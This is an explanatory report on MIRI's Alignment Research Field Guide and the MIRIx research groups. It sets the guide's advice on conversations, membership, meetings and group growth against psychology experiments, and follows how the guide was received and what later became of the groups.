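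| What "if it took the other note" means | Take the 5 | Take the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A different program goes past the scanner | $25 | $10 |
| Program p goes past the scanner, then the hand moves | $25 | $30 |

Ruth speaks for the first time. "I think Ines has been assuming the top row and Tom the bottom one. You'd give the agent opposite advice."

The confusion became clear in the notation when Tom tried to put an Action where the room takes a Program. "If the agent took the 10" sounds complete in English, but once the room has a scanner, the phrase leaves out what the scanner reads. Tom's first version of the room suits an agent outside its world, such as AIXI, but it failed when the agent's own program became part of the room.

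The types don't show which row is right. An agent that follows the top row takes the 5 and leaves with $25, while one that follows the bottom row takes the 10 and leaves with only $10, because the scanner predicted its choice. This is the same dispute as in Newcomb's problem, and causal decision theory favours the bottom row. The agent can't avoid the dispute by leaving p alone and reasoning from "if p takes the 10", because that brings back the trivially true statements that participants discussed at MIRI's workshop in May 2015.

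Suppose Ines now settles on the top row. The proposal is clear enough for Tom to criticize, and he might ask which program swap returns, since infinitely many programs take the 10. The choice makes no difference with this scanner, but it would if the scanner also charged a dollar for every line of code. The types also allow a useless version of swap that returns p for every action. A stricter type could require a program that performs the given action, but the group would still have to choose among all the programs that do.

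### What waiting does to a group

When two people do most of the talking, everyone else has to wait, and psychologists have measured the effect of waiting in brainstorming sessions. In 1957 Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed that the average person can think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Researchers tested this by comparing real groups with the pooled ideas of the same number of people working separately, counting duplicates once. Diehl and Stroebe's *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (1987) listed 22 such experiments. People working separately produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four, all with pairs, found no difference, though a fifth experiment with pairs found that they produced fewer ideas together.

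Diehl and Stroebe then looked for the cause in an experiment, one of several, in which 60 psychology students in groups of four had 15 minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment in Germany. Some sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when another member of their group was speaking. The experimenters told some of these students to speak only when nobody else was, and others to ignore the lights.

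| Condition | Average number of different ideas from four people |
|---|---|
| Together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, able to hear one another | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, unable to hear one another | 46 |
| Separate rooms, speaking at any time | 103 |
| Working alone, without lights | 106 |

Having to take turns cut the number of ideas by more than half, even when the students couldn't hear one another, though there were only three groups in each condition. A shortage of speaking time doesn't fully explain the difference, since the face-to-face groups talked for only 73 per cent of the session. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people can keep only a few ideas in mind, so waiting to express them prevents new ones from developing. They also thought that people in a group might feel less obliged to fill the time.

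In 1991 Mullen, Johnson and Salas combined the existing experiments and confirmed that groups did worse, in quality as well as quantity. The loss was greater in larger groups, when an experimenter was present, and when people spoke their ideas instead of writing them. They thought this pattern fitted social explanations better than procedural ones such as turn-taking. Stroebe and Diehl published a criticism of the analysis the same year. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx still call turn-taking an important cause, although Stroebe is hardly neutral, having criticized the 1991 analysis.

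Either explanation is a problem for the guide. When two people in a group of five talk, the other three wait and watch them. A group that wants as many ideas as possible should not work this way. Diehl and Stroebe recommended that people develop ideas alone, then meet to discuss and evaluate them. Writing ideas down may also help. Paulus, Baruah and Kenworthy (2018), in *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations*, report a workshop in which people who shared ideas on slips of paper produced twice as many in a short session as people who spoke. This suggests that everyone in a research group should write their own questions before anyone reads one out, and that the audience should have paper. Splitting a meeting into smaller groups also leaves fewer people waiting.

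But the guide's conversations are mostly for developing an idea that somebody already has. In a brainstorming session, each suggestion takes a few seconds and mostly stands on its own, and researchers can count the results. Paulus and colleagues recommend telling people to state their suggestions briefly, without elaborating. A mathematical idea may take half an hour to explain, and if one step is wrong, everything after it may be worthless. Ten people who each produce ten conjectures haven't necessarily made more progress than two people who find out why one conjecture is false. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how to fill the whiteboard with questions, but weak evidence about how to discuss one of them.

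### Whether to hold back criticism

Osborn's rules forbid criticism during brainstorming, and some evidence supports his reason. Diehl and Stroebe asked 36 students to brainstorm alone and told some of them that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror, or that other students would later see a video. Those students averaged about 26 ideas on each topic, compared with about 47 for the rest. But the threat came from outsiders, and a receiver who asks hard questions may not have the same effect.

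In *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*, Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues (2004) tested Osborn's rule by analysing 91 groups of five, 52 in the United States and 39 in France, each with one member taking notes. The groups had 20 minutes to suggest ways of reducing traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area or Paris. The experimenters told some groups not to criticise and others to debate and even criticise one another's ideas. The rest received no special instructions.

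The groups encouraged to debate voiced 23.1 ideas on average, those told not to criticise voiced 21.2, and those without special instructions voiced 17.9. The debate groups clearly did better than those without special instructions, but their lead over the groups told not to criticise was too small to rule out chance. Chance became an unlikely explanation for that lead when Nemeth and colleagues added the ideas that people wrote down individually after the discussion. On this combined measure, which credits each person with a quarter of the group's ideas, the average was 7.4 with debate and 6.9 with the ban on criticism. They counted the ideas without rating them, so the result doesn't show that criticism made the ideas better.

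The effect of criticism may depend on whether people are competing. Jared Curhan, Tatiana Labuzova and Aditi Mehta ran 100 brainstorming sessions with people affected by a controversial redevelopment near the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT Sloan's *Does criticism help or hinder creativity in brainstorming?* (2020) explains that they told half the groups that the planning committee would see all their ideas. The other groups had to choose their best ideas for special emphasis, which made the session competitive. Walsh's *Should we allow criticism while brainstorming?* reports that encouraging criticism in the cooperative groups led to 16 per cent more ideas, which outside observers rated 17 per cent more creative. In the competitive groups, it led to 16 per cent fewer ideas, rated 23 per cent less creative.

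MIRI wanted the receiver to understand an idea first and criticize it later. Neither experiment tested this, because neither compared early criticism with late criticism. The results do count against banning criticism altogether, which MIRI never proposed. A research group would normally be cooperative, since everyone gains if somebody solves the problem. It may become more competitive when members have to choose whose question to work on, and Curhan's results suggest that this would be a bad time for criticism.

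Research on devil's advocates gives more reason to doubt the value of defending absurd positions. Nemeth and colleagues say that role-played disagreement doesn't stimulate creative thought as well as real disagreement does. In one earlier experiment, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for what they already believed. In Behavioral Scientist's interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. If a member of the group sincerely disagrees, it is probably better to hear from them. But MIRI recommends provocation mainly for moments when nobody has anything to say, and defending an absurd position may still be more useful than silence.

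### Two people or more

Puzzles with a right answer are closer to mathematics than brainstorming is, and pairs did worse than larger groups in several experiments on such puzzles. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), each of ten letters stood for a different number. On each turn, people proposed an equation in letters, saw the answer in letters and guessed at the code. Groups of three, four and five did about equally well, and all needed fewer turns than pairs. Scientific American reported that pairs did no better than two people working separately. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, likewise found that groups of three beat both pairs and individuals at cryptarithmetic, in which people work out which digit each letter in a sum stands for.

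A larger study used a logic puzzle about four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Most people choose the vowel and the even number. The right answer is the vowel and the odd number, because a vowel behind the odd number would break the rule, while no letter behind the even number could break it.

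Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024), in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, analysed 500 online conversations about this puzzle among groups of two to five. Discussion raised the average score from 0.59 to 0.72 out of 1. In 44 per cent of the groups where at least one person finished with the right answer, nobody had started with it, so those groups can't have found it just by copying a member who already had it.

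Groups of three or more improved more than pairs (p = 0.03), although the difference between pairs and groups of exactly three could easily have been chance (p = 0.17). The number of different answers that members brought to the discussion predicted improvement better than group size did. Once Karadzhov and colleagues accounted for the number of different answers, group size did not help predict improvement. A third person may therefore help mainly by bringing another idea, and may help less if they think like the other two.

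The study also gives some support for the receiver's questions. Groups that more often asked for the reasons behind an answer tended to discuss a larger number of different answers, with a correlation of 0.41. For questions about which answer to choose, the correlation was 0.26. Karadzhov and colleagues only observed these conversations, so the questions may not have caused the variety, since people who already disagree have more reason to ask one another why.

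Studies of learning are less consistent. *Dyads or quads?* describes research in which pairs did better than larger groups, including a six-week course on artificial intelligence where pairs beat groups of three on motivation and the quality of joint problem-solving. It also cites studies that favoured groups of four, and reports no consensus on the best size.

The puzzle results conflict with the guide only if its two-person conversations take place without an audience. MIRI allows others to listen, interrupt briefly and change places with the speakers. That may be enough to get the benefit of a third person. But these experiments didn't control who spoke, so they can't show whether a quiet third member is as useful as a talkative one. The puzzles also have answers that people can recognise once somebody explains them. In research on an open problem, a third person may add another opinion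 without making it easier to tell who is right.

### Comments from people who run research groups

Someone from the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness, welcomed MIRI's model and added that groups work better when all their members talk to one another about equally. The institute regularly scheduled one-to-one conversations, usually by video when meeting in person was difficult, and made it easy for people to ask for more. These gave each pair a chance to sort out misunderstandings and notice each other's blind spots. A group of five has ten pairs, so giving each pair half an hour would take five hours, or less if two pairs talked at once. One-to-one conversations fit MIRI's preference for two speakers, prevent the same confident pair from doing all the talking, and give each person a chance to speak without an audience.

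The full-time alignment researcher who reviewed the guide found this model its most useful part for someone working without a team. They believed they had been using it by instinct for years, but having it spelled out made it easier to work out what was wrong with a conversation or to explain the method to someone less used to it. For example, two people who keep interrupting each other may both be trying to transmit, while a person who falls silent after every objection may have been criticized too early. This benefit differs in kind from those in the experiments, and nobody seems to have measured it.

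The organiser of an AI safety meetup in Paris recognised the model in a session they had run in January 2019, two months before MIRI published the guide. The organiser had prepared readings on training AI systems from human preferences, but realised mid-monologue that the well-qualified guests didn't know enough of the basics to ask interesting questions. So the organiser asked what each guest would do if they were the last alignment researcher on Earth and could not recruit anyone else. A teenager who had competed in international programming olympiads took the marker and began writing out the probabilities, and the organiser started asking questions.

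## The guide on starting and keeping a group

MIRI's Alignment Research Field Guide recommends starting with one or two other people, and no more, and trying to do research together once or a few times. It is much easier to agree on a direction with one partner than with six. Once you have a partner or two you enjoy making progress with, the guide suggests advertising a meetup for newcomers, like the one in Paris. MIRI calls this a "large" meeting, by which it means three to six new people and definitely not twenty or thirty.

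The schedule should suit the founders. MIRI suggests meeting weekly, fortnightly or monthly, for anything from an hour to a whole day. There may be no time that suits everyone, and moving the meeting each time puts people off, so a group should accept absences and expect members to come to roughly 70 to 90 per cent of meetings. If five members each come to 80 per cent of meetings, independently of one another, all five will be there only about a third of the time. At least three will be there 94 per cent of the time, which is enough for two speakers and an audience.

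At the first large meeting, the group formally elects a president. MIRI expected many presidents to do very little, but thought it extremely useful for one person to have the moral authority to set agendas, choose between good options and keep everyone on track. The group might also elect a secretary, or someone to look after the room and the food.

This election fits badly with MIRI's advice that a large influx of members is rarely useful, and that it is far better to add people one or two at a time, with plenty of time to absorb the group's culture. If two or three founders invite three to six others, newcomers will make up between half and three quarters of the meeting. People who have never seen the group work could outvote the people they are supposed to learn from. The founders could avoid this by adding people over several meetings and holding the election later.

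### Why growing slowly might help

*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) tested slow growth with a game in which each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7. A player's pay depends on their own choice and the lowest choice in the group. Each player earns 90 cents if everyone chooses 7 and 30 cents if everyone chooses 1. But a player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 loses 30 cents, so it only makes sense to choose a high effort if you trust everyone else to do the same.

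In earlier experiments with this game, 86 per cent of pairs reached the best outcome by the fifth round, while groups of six or more almost always ended up at the worst. The five groups that Weber started with twelve people also ended up at the worst outcome. He started other groups with two players and gradually added more until there were twelve. When the newcomers had seen the results of every earlier round, several groups stayed above the lowest effort, and at least one stayed at 7. Every group fell to 1 when the newcomers didn't know the history.

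This supports adding members slowly and showing them how the group works before they join. The minutes that MIRI suggests keeping in a permanent place could help newcomers learn this. However, the players in the game couldn't talk to one another, and one lazy player spoiled the round for everyone. Research depends more on a group's best idea than on its worst, so the game is a better model of whether members prepare for meetings than of whether they discover anything.

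### A sample meeting

MIRI recommends a quiet, private room with comfortable seats and whiteboards, though a living room will do. It also suggests a structure for the meeting. The clock times below are invented, since MIRI specifies only 45 minutes of discussion and a break of five or ten minutes.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2.00 | Everyone adds questions, topics and confusions to a public list |
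| 2.10 | People propose topics they are excited about, and the others choose which to join |
| 2.15 | The small groups talk for 45 minutes |
| 3.00 | Everyone comes back together and discusses what happened |
| 3.10 | Break |
| 3.20 | People add new questions to the list, and the process repeats |
| 4.30 | The group agrees on the date of the next meeting |

If there are several rounds, MIRI suggests making one of the breaks longer, perhaps for a meal. It also suggests that someone email everyone the questions people plan to think about, and that the group decide in advance who will lead what next time, so those people have a reason to prepare and turn up.

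MIRI devoted a long passage to food. It thought people nearly always underestimate how much food matters and settle on something like ten dollars' worth of chips. It said they should instead ask what they would pay for a 15 per cent improvement in the group's thinking, mood and satisfaction. If six people meet for four hours and value their time at $20 an hour, their time is worth $480, and 15 per cent of that is $72, or $12 each. MIRI gave no evidence that good food has an effect of this size, but food does cost little compared with the value of the group's time. MIRI also advised against buying only junk food, which it thought makes people worse at thinking later on.

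### How much to read

MIRI wanted groups to mix activities such as reading papers, giving presentations, holding discussions and writing proofs. Fewer than half of the meetings, and ideally fewer than a third, should centre on existing material.

The limit follows from MIRI's view that people become researchers by practising independent thought. It also keeps a group from drifting into reading by default, because a paper is the easiest thing to put on the agenda when nobody has prepared anything. The experiments on trying problems before a lesson give some support for thinking first, but they don't show what share of meetings should go to reading. A group like the one in Waterloo, which needed lectures in logic to follow MIRI's papers, might reasonably read more at first.

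MIRI also suggests choosing one area for six months or a year and leaving perhaps every third meeting free for something else. If the Los Angeles group had picked a new subject every month, it would probably have given up on the Benford test.

### Choosing members

MIRI's advice on membership, loyalty and norms is among the models it calls "half-baked". Its advice on membership is the harshest. Turning someone away after a meeting or two is awkward, but MIRI thought it would be worse to let the whole group be wrecked out of shyness. It wanted a clear distinction between being welcome at a meeting and being a full member. Known decision-makers would choose members by fiat, without having to explain their choices. They were to trust their instincts and not invite anyone who seemed a poor match for the group's "vibe".

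MIRI also suggests asking for several recommendations or holding interviews, partly because a formal process feels fairer. New members might sign a pledge, for example to attend half of all meetings or to keep discussions confidential. The guide advises groups to set only standards they are willing to enforce.

There is a reasonable case for letting organisers decide without explanation. A group of five volunteers has no manager to deal with someone who takes over every conversation, and it may not survive if two of the others stop coming. If the organisers had to prove their case before acting, many would wait until it was too late.

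But a vibe is a poor measure of research ability. People often feel most at ease with others like themselves, so organisers who rely on instinct may favour applicants of their own age, sex or education without realising it. Nobody is likely to notice the pattern if organisers don't have to give reasons. The group may also end up with people who think alike. In the online puzzle groups that Karadzhov and colleagues studied, discussion helped more when members started with a larger number of different answers.

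Exclusion could also have serious consequences, because MIRI used the groups to find people to hire and to invite to its workshops. Someone turned away by the only group in their city would lose that route to MIRI, without learning why, unless they started their own group.

MIRI gives one safeguard, which is not to make someone a decision-maker unless you trust their judgement without an explanation. Members who never hear the reasons for decisions, though, have little to base that trust on. The president is elected, but MIRI doesn't suggest a fixed term, an appeal or a way to remove a bad president.

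A group could instead judge applicants by what they have already done. Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013), in *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs*, cite an experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which members saw how much each applicant had contributed before voting on whom to admit. Choosing members this way could raise contributions. A MIRIx group could do something similar because people attend meetings before they join. After three or four meetings, the organisers would know whether a visitor prepares, listens and helps other people develop their ideas. Deciding by fiat seems easier to defend when removing someone disruptive than when choosing among promising applicants.

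### Demands that grow with status

MIRI explains how groups win loyalty with the example of a martial arts school, where people see at each stage that the more they put in, the more they get out. On the first day, the instructors ask you to kick a target and yell, and soon they reward you with a belt. As a yellow belt, you might spend a few minutes correcting white belts, who have to bow to you and call you "sir" or "ma'am". A black belt may eventually become a paid instructor or open a new branch.

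MIRI expected a lack of commitment in groups that ask little or nothing of their members. To prevent this, a MIRIx group might ask every newcomer to read a particular paper or give a ten-minute talk at their third meeting. At about their fifth meeting, the newcomer might set the agenda and divide people into smaller groups.

Psychologists have tested whether people like a group more when it is hard to join. For *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, Aronson and Mills (1959) recruited 63 women for discussions about the psychology of sex. Before joining, a third had to read twelve obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to the experimenter. Another third read five milder words, and the rest read nothing. All of them then listened to the same recorded discussion of animal sexual behaviour, which the experimenters had deliberately made dull and incoherent.

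| Entry requirement | Average rating of the discussion and its members (maximum 255) |
|---|---|
| Severe | 195.3 |
| Mild | 171.1 |
| None | 166.7 |

Aronson and Mills assigned the women at random, so the difference can't be due to keener people choosing the harder entry. They proposed that people feel uncomfortable about having suffered for something worthless, and reduce the discomfort by persuading themselves that the group is good.

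This gives little support to MIRI's early demands, which are more like the mild test, and the mild test had no appreciable effect. It also suggests that a research group shouldn't want this kind of loyalty, because the women who had suffered most gave the highest ratings to a discussion that was designed to be bad. People working without a supervisor already find it hard to tell when their research is going nowhere, and this loyalty could make it harder.

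Gerard and Mathewson's *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966) repeated the experiment with changes meant to rule out other explanations. Kamau's *What does being initiated severely into a group do?* (2013) replicated it with 70 people and rewarded about half of them for completing the initiation. The effect of severity depended on whether people got the reward. This complicates any comparison with a group that follows each demand with a gain in status.

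Outside the laboratory, severity seems to matter less. Lodewijkx and Syroit (2001) compared two Dutch student societies in *Affiliation During Naturalistic Severe and Mild Initiations*. One took away newcomers' names, clothes and watches, gave them little food or sleep and made them dig ditches. The other let them keep their names and drink alcohol. Shortly before full admission, newcomers rated their liking for the group at 3.96 and 4.16 out of 5 in two samples from the severe society, and at 4.12 in the mild one. The societies also differed in size, politics and sex, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of severity. Newcomers who spent more time in friendly conversation liked their group somewhat more, and those in a worse mood liked it less.

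Cimino and Thomas (2022), in *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?*, followed six sets of recruits to an American fraternity and found little support for the idea that harsh treatment unites people. According to The Daily Texan's *Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities* (2022), the recruits answered five surveys during a ten-week induction. Harshness had a slight positive relationship with solidarity, but how much fun the recruits had mattered far more. A MIRIx group may therefore build more loyalty by having dinner after meetings than by setting a hard entrance test.

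### Demands that keep people out

Demands might also help by discouraging people who would take more than they give. Iannaccone (1992) used this idea in *Sacrifice and Stigma* to explain why religious groups with strange and burdensome rules can succeed even if their members are perfectly rational. He also applied the argument to nonreligious groups.

Aimone and colleagues tested it with 120 students in groups of four. Each student had ten tokens. A token was worth 1 point to a student who kept it, while a token given to the group earned each member 0.4 points. If everyone gave everything, each would earn 16 points instead of 10, but each student could always earn more by keeping their own tokens.

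In another version, students could choose to make the tokens they kept less valuable, and the experimenters grouped students who made similar choices. If a kept token is worth only 0.6 points, someone who keeps all ten loses 4 points, while someone who gives them all away loses nothing. The sacrifice therefore puts off selfish people more than generous ones. It also reduces what anyone who joins loses by giving up a token, from 0.6 points to 0.2.

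Among students who had already played the ordinary game, those in groups with a real sacrifice gave 3.75 tokens on average, against 1.34 in groups that chose the minimum. Students who never gave anything chose to make a real sacrifice only about one time in six, while the other types did so 42 to 59 per cent of the time. However, average earnings rose only slightly, and the groups with a real sacrifice were riskier because a few selfish people joined them anyway.

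MIRI's demands have an advantage over these, since a talk is useful to the group as well as demanding for the speaker. But giving a talk is harder for someone with small children or two jobs, so a group that uses talks to test commitment will lose some committed people too.

There is also some doubt about whether demanding entry requirements work without religion. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, studied 83 American communes of the nineteenth century. Religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer than those that demanded less, but this was not true of secular communes. In an abstract reproduced by the journalist Hank Nuwer, Shaver and colleagues report no evident relationship between the burdens on members and trust in secular groups, and suggest that such groups lack repeated rituals tied to supernatural beliefs.

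### Structure and norms

MIRI thought newcomers would flounder if a group had no clear way of doing things. If newcomers can see from the start what the group is like, they can judge for themselves whether they fit, so organisers have to turn fewer people away. But members who can never change the structure will get frustrated and pursue their interests elsewhere. MIRI therefore recommended giving members more say over time, as experienced martial artists have over their own training.

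Research on scientific teams gives another reason to share control. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, estimated the proportion of members with a leading role on the teams behind more than 16 million papers. Teams led by a few members produced less novel work than more equal teams. The pattern held for the same person across teams of the same size. A president who books rooms and keeps time probably does no harm, but one who always chooses the research question might. Letting newcomers set the agenda by their fifth meeting would help prevent that.

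MIRI's advice on norms is based on the idea that behavior becomes normal when nobody challenges it. Suppose one member keeps interrupting and another objects. If everyone else stays silent, the person who objected looks like the troublemaker, and next time nobody will speak up. MIRI therefore wanted the others to support the objector openly, so that someone trying to follow the rules is never alone in a conflict with someone who isn't. It also advised groups to decide in advance whether interruptions and digressions are acceptable.

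This support could also protect a bad decision. MIRI tells groups to defend their decision-making structures and to be consistent about what ends a discussion. A member who questions why the president rejected an applicant may then seem to be breaking a norm, and find everyone else on the president's side. MIRI does ask for a culture of disagreement that is polite enough not to become abusive. That culture can restrain a president only if members are free to disagree about who joins the group, as well as about mathematics.

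University groups also lose members to graduation, so MIRI advised them to have younger students invested and ready to take over. A group of six whose members each stay for three years must replace two a year. Adding one or two people each term is enough, provided some join well before the founders leave.

### Small and large research teams

MIRI preferred to start small because small groups are easier to organise. They may also do a different kind of research. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, an early version of an influential 2019 article in *Nature*, analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. Their measure of disruption depends on what later work cites. For any paper, let F be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the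 number that cite only its references. The disruption index is

(F − B) / (F + B + R).

If F is 60 and B and R are both 20, the index is 0.4. A high score means later researchers mostly use the paper without going back to the earlier work it built on. A negative score means they usually cite it along with that work, so the paper developed existing ideas instead of replacing them.

Larger teams had lower scores. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the most-cited 5 per cent, but 72 per cent more likely to write one in the most disruptive 5 per cent. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers that the same scientists wrote in teams of different sizes and controlled for subject. The consistent exceptions were fields close to alignment research, such as engineering and computing, where much of the important work appears in conference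 papers, which the data left out.

*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, October 2026) argued that the finding comes largely from the length of reference lists. Larger teams cite more references, so later authors are more likely to cite one of them too, which lowers the score. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar length, the larger teams scored as more disruptive. They got the same result with a new measure that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores.

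In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied that the new measure can hardly detect work that develops earlier ideas. Suppose 1,000 later papers cite a paper and only 350 cite one of its references. At least 650 cite the paper without the reference, so this comparison always makes the paper look disruptive, however much it builds on that reference. Most references have few citations, so they push the average up. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that the original index classed as developing earlier work, the new measure classed 106 as disruptive. Lin and colleagues also found that among papers with equally long reference lists, teams were still more likely than single authors to write strongly developmental ones.

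The reply is a serious problem for the new measure, but less so for the test with deleted references, which used the original index. The time allowed for citations does not explain the disagreement either. In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) had answered earlier critics by showing that large teams look more disruptive after five years but less disruptive after ten or more. But Huang and Xie found that large teams were more disruptive over every period from two to thirty years. However, they acknowledge that deleting references also changes other things the index depends on.

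Even if the original finding is right, it is weak evidence for choosing three members over six. Nobody assigned the scientists to teams at random, and the number of authors on a paper can differ from the number of people who met to discuss it, as it did in Los Angeles.

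## What the groups did after the guide (2019 to 2023)

Most of the public response to MIRI's field guide came from readers of LessWrong, where Abram Demski had posted it. The site's moderators "curated" the post, meaning they recommended it to all the site's users. The moderator who chose it valued it both as a guide to alignment research and as general advice for setting up local research groups. The post has 266 points from readers' votes, the tenth-highest total for a LessWrong post from 2019.

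At the end of 2020, LessWrong asked its users to reassess the posts of 2019. According to *The LessWrong 2019 Review* (2020), anyone who had registered before 2019 could nominate posts, review those with at least two nominations, and vote in January. Voting was based on quadratic voting. In the standard version, a voter uses n² points from a fixed allotment to give one post n votes. Giving five votes to one post takes 25 points, while giving one vote to each of five posts takes 5, so voters have a reason to save their strongest support for the posts they care about most.

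Arnold and Habryka reported in *The 2019 Review votes are in!* (2021) that 88 people voted. Among the 61 voters who had earned at least 1,000 points on the site, the guide tied with five other posts for places 46 to 51 out of 115. That is slightly above the middle, and every post on the list had been nominated by other users. The drop from tenth place by points probably means little, because Habryka saw hardly any correlation between a post's points and its result in the review. A post about ignoring your emotions, which ranked fourth by points, was in the same tie as the guide.

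Research by people connected with the MIRIx groups ranked higher. "Risks from Learned Optimization" came second, and its authors included Scott Garrabrant and Vladimir Mikulik, the contact for the Oxford group. Demski's post "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" came third.

In late 2021, LessWrong printed about 60 of the posts in a set of four small books, *The Engines of Cognition*. Ben Pace's *Book Launch* (2021) lists the guide in the volume on modularity. One reader had wanted a printed copy for easy reference, though they thought it might work better as a separate pamphlet. As of 2026, the guide is still on the AI Alignment Forum's *Community* page, where people look for events and local groups.

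### What readers thought of it

One reviewer had never read a better guide to discovering new ideas with other people. The full-time alignment researcher who reviewed it had no plans to start a group, so they considered how useful it would be to different kinds of reader. They thought it best suited aspiring researchers who wanted a group. They expected the practical instructions for getting started to be the most helpful part for someone who already worked in the field and wanted to build a team, because that person would probably understand the social side. The reviewer thought MIRI's advice to ask more of members as their status grows was less obvious than the rest of the social advice.

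The main complaint was that MIRI had framed the guide too narrowly. One reviewer called it a great tutorial on running a research group and thought it could have been useful to anyone building a serious intellectual community, but felt the framing made it seem relevant only to alignment. Another reader enjoyed both the opening arguments and the practical advice but felt they didn't belong together, because the advice would suit a research group on any subject.

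They have a point, since MIRI's advice about food, presidents and new members has nothing to do with AI. A group working on alignment could make the opposite complaint, that MIRI gave it very little help in judging whether a question mattered for alignment. MIRI seems to have been happy with the guide's breadth. In its year-end fundraising appeal, MIRI (2019) listed the guide among its major write-ups and called it "very accessible and broadly applicable".

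One reader praised the guide's introduction but stopped reading there, "for the reasons specified in it". MIRI had asked people to follow whichever policy would do the most good if everyone like them followed it, and this reader apparently decided that people like them should do something else. In that sense the reader acted on the guide, which few other people are on record as having done.

### An evening in Paris

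The most detailed account of a meeting like those MIRI recommended comes from the organiser of Paris AI Safety, a meetup that was not a MIRIx group. In January 2019 they held a session on training AI systems from human preferences, a method in which a system learns a task from people's judgements of its behaviour. They offered material at several levels of difficulty: a podcast, a blog post by OpenAI, the original research paper and a more recent one.

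The guests were a PhD student in economics, someone with a background in computer science research, and the teenager who had competed in programming olympiads. All three had heard the term "reinforcement learning", but none could explain the basic setup, in which an agent takes actions in an environment and learns from the rewards it receives. The session ran from 7 to 9 pm. The organiser later agreed with MIRI that $10 worth of chips was not enough food for four people.

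When nobody could ask interesting questions about the topic, the organiser dropped the plan and tried to think of what the guests would like to know. The organiser began telling the teenager about applying to a MIRI summer programme the year before. This led to the question about being the last alignment researcher on Earth, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen of MIRI had asked in the interview.

Everyone became excited. The teenager went to the board and wrote p₀ for the probability that AI researchers would solve the problem without him, and p₁ for the probability that his own contribution would do harm. The organiser didn't record the rest of the calculation, but here is one way to finish it. Suppose that if the others were going to fail, his work would save them with probability q, and that if they were going to succeed, it would ruin their success with probability p₁. He improves the overall chance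 of success if

(1 − p₀) · q > p₀ · p₁.

If p₀ is 0.2 and p₁ is 0.1, then q has to be greater than 0.025. So he should work on the problem even if he has only a 3 per cent chance of rescuing a failed effort. This is the kind of progress MIRI hoped for from an afternoon's work, because it turns a vague question about what to do with your life into a claim whose terms people can dispute, for example by objecting that he has no way to estimate q.

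The organiser thought the evening changed from a polite gathering into the most interesting discussion of 2019 once they started asking questions they were truly curious about. The guests presumably learned little about reinforcement learning, but the organiser's account agrees with MIRI's advice to follow whatever seems alive and interesting. However, the meeting took place two months before the guide appeared, so nobody there was trying out its advice. The organiser described the evening in a comment on the guide, and may have remembered best the parts that matched what they had just read. The successful question also came from a MIRI interview, so the evening isn't independent support for MIRI's approach.

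In the same comment, the organiser urged others who ran alignment events to reread the guide before and after every meetup and to describe their experiences underneath. Nobody who commented on or reviewed the guide there went on to describe a meeting based on its advice.

A commenter from the Qualia Research Institute said its members had independently arrived at some methods similar to the guide's. The commenter recommended regular one-to-one conversations and a chat program, such as Slack, for keeping track of references and discussions. Links shared in chat felt like discoveries to the commenter, but could feel like homework elsewhere. MIRI had suggested keeping the group's list of questions on a whiteboard or in a shared Google document. The commenter found chat far more useful than shared documents when a good question started many conversations at once, because people who had been away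 could see what had happened.

### Irvine, Seattle and Vancouver

When MIRI announced the guide in March 2019, it said several MIRIx groups had recently become more active and named three as examples. The table compares that announcement with MIRI's last published list of groups.

| Group | March 2019 | MIRI's last list |
|---|---|---|
| Irvine, California | Daniel Herrmann (spelled "Hermann" by MIRI) is starting a group at the university | Not listed |
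| Seattle | A small group is restarting and doing more; the contact is Pasha Kamyshev | Listed, with Kamyshev as contact |
| Vancouver | Andrew McKnight and Evan Gaensbauer want more people to come to events | Listed, with Gaensbauer as the only contact |

A brief search found no reports of later meetings, topics or research from any of these groups. They may still have met, since a few friends reading papers together have no reason to publish minutes. Sam Eisenstat's report from Waterloo is unusual even for the earlier years. But the first groups in Los Angeles and Tel Aviv announced their meetings publicly because they wanted people to come, and the Vancouver organisers also wanted people to come in 2019.

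It is unknown why Irvine is missing from the last list. Herrmann's group may never have started, it may have stopped when members left the university, or MIRI might have forgotten to list it. The University of California, Irvine, now has a group called AI Safety at UCI, which works towards interpretable and aligned AI, but nothing in its description connects it with Herrmann or MIRIx.

The Seattle group was restarting in 2019, so it had evidently lapsed before. It could have lapsed again without MIRI changing the list, which gives only group names and contacts, with no dates. The list has 15 groups, one more than MIRI counted as active in March 2015. If MIRI removed groups only when asked to, that total is almost no evidence of how many were still meeting.

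*The remarkable story of AIGS Canada*, an account of how a national AI safety organisation began, gives a little indirect evidence about Vancouver. In the summer of 2022, it says, Canada had only "a couple local meetups", one of them in Toronto, and a few dozen people who had come across the concerns about advanced AI and wanted to act on them. If MIRIxVancouver was still meeting, it was one of very few such groups in the country and can't have been large.

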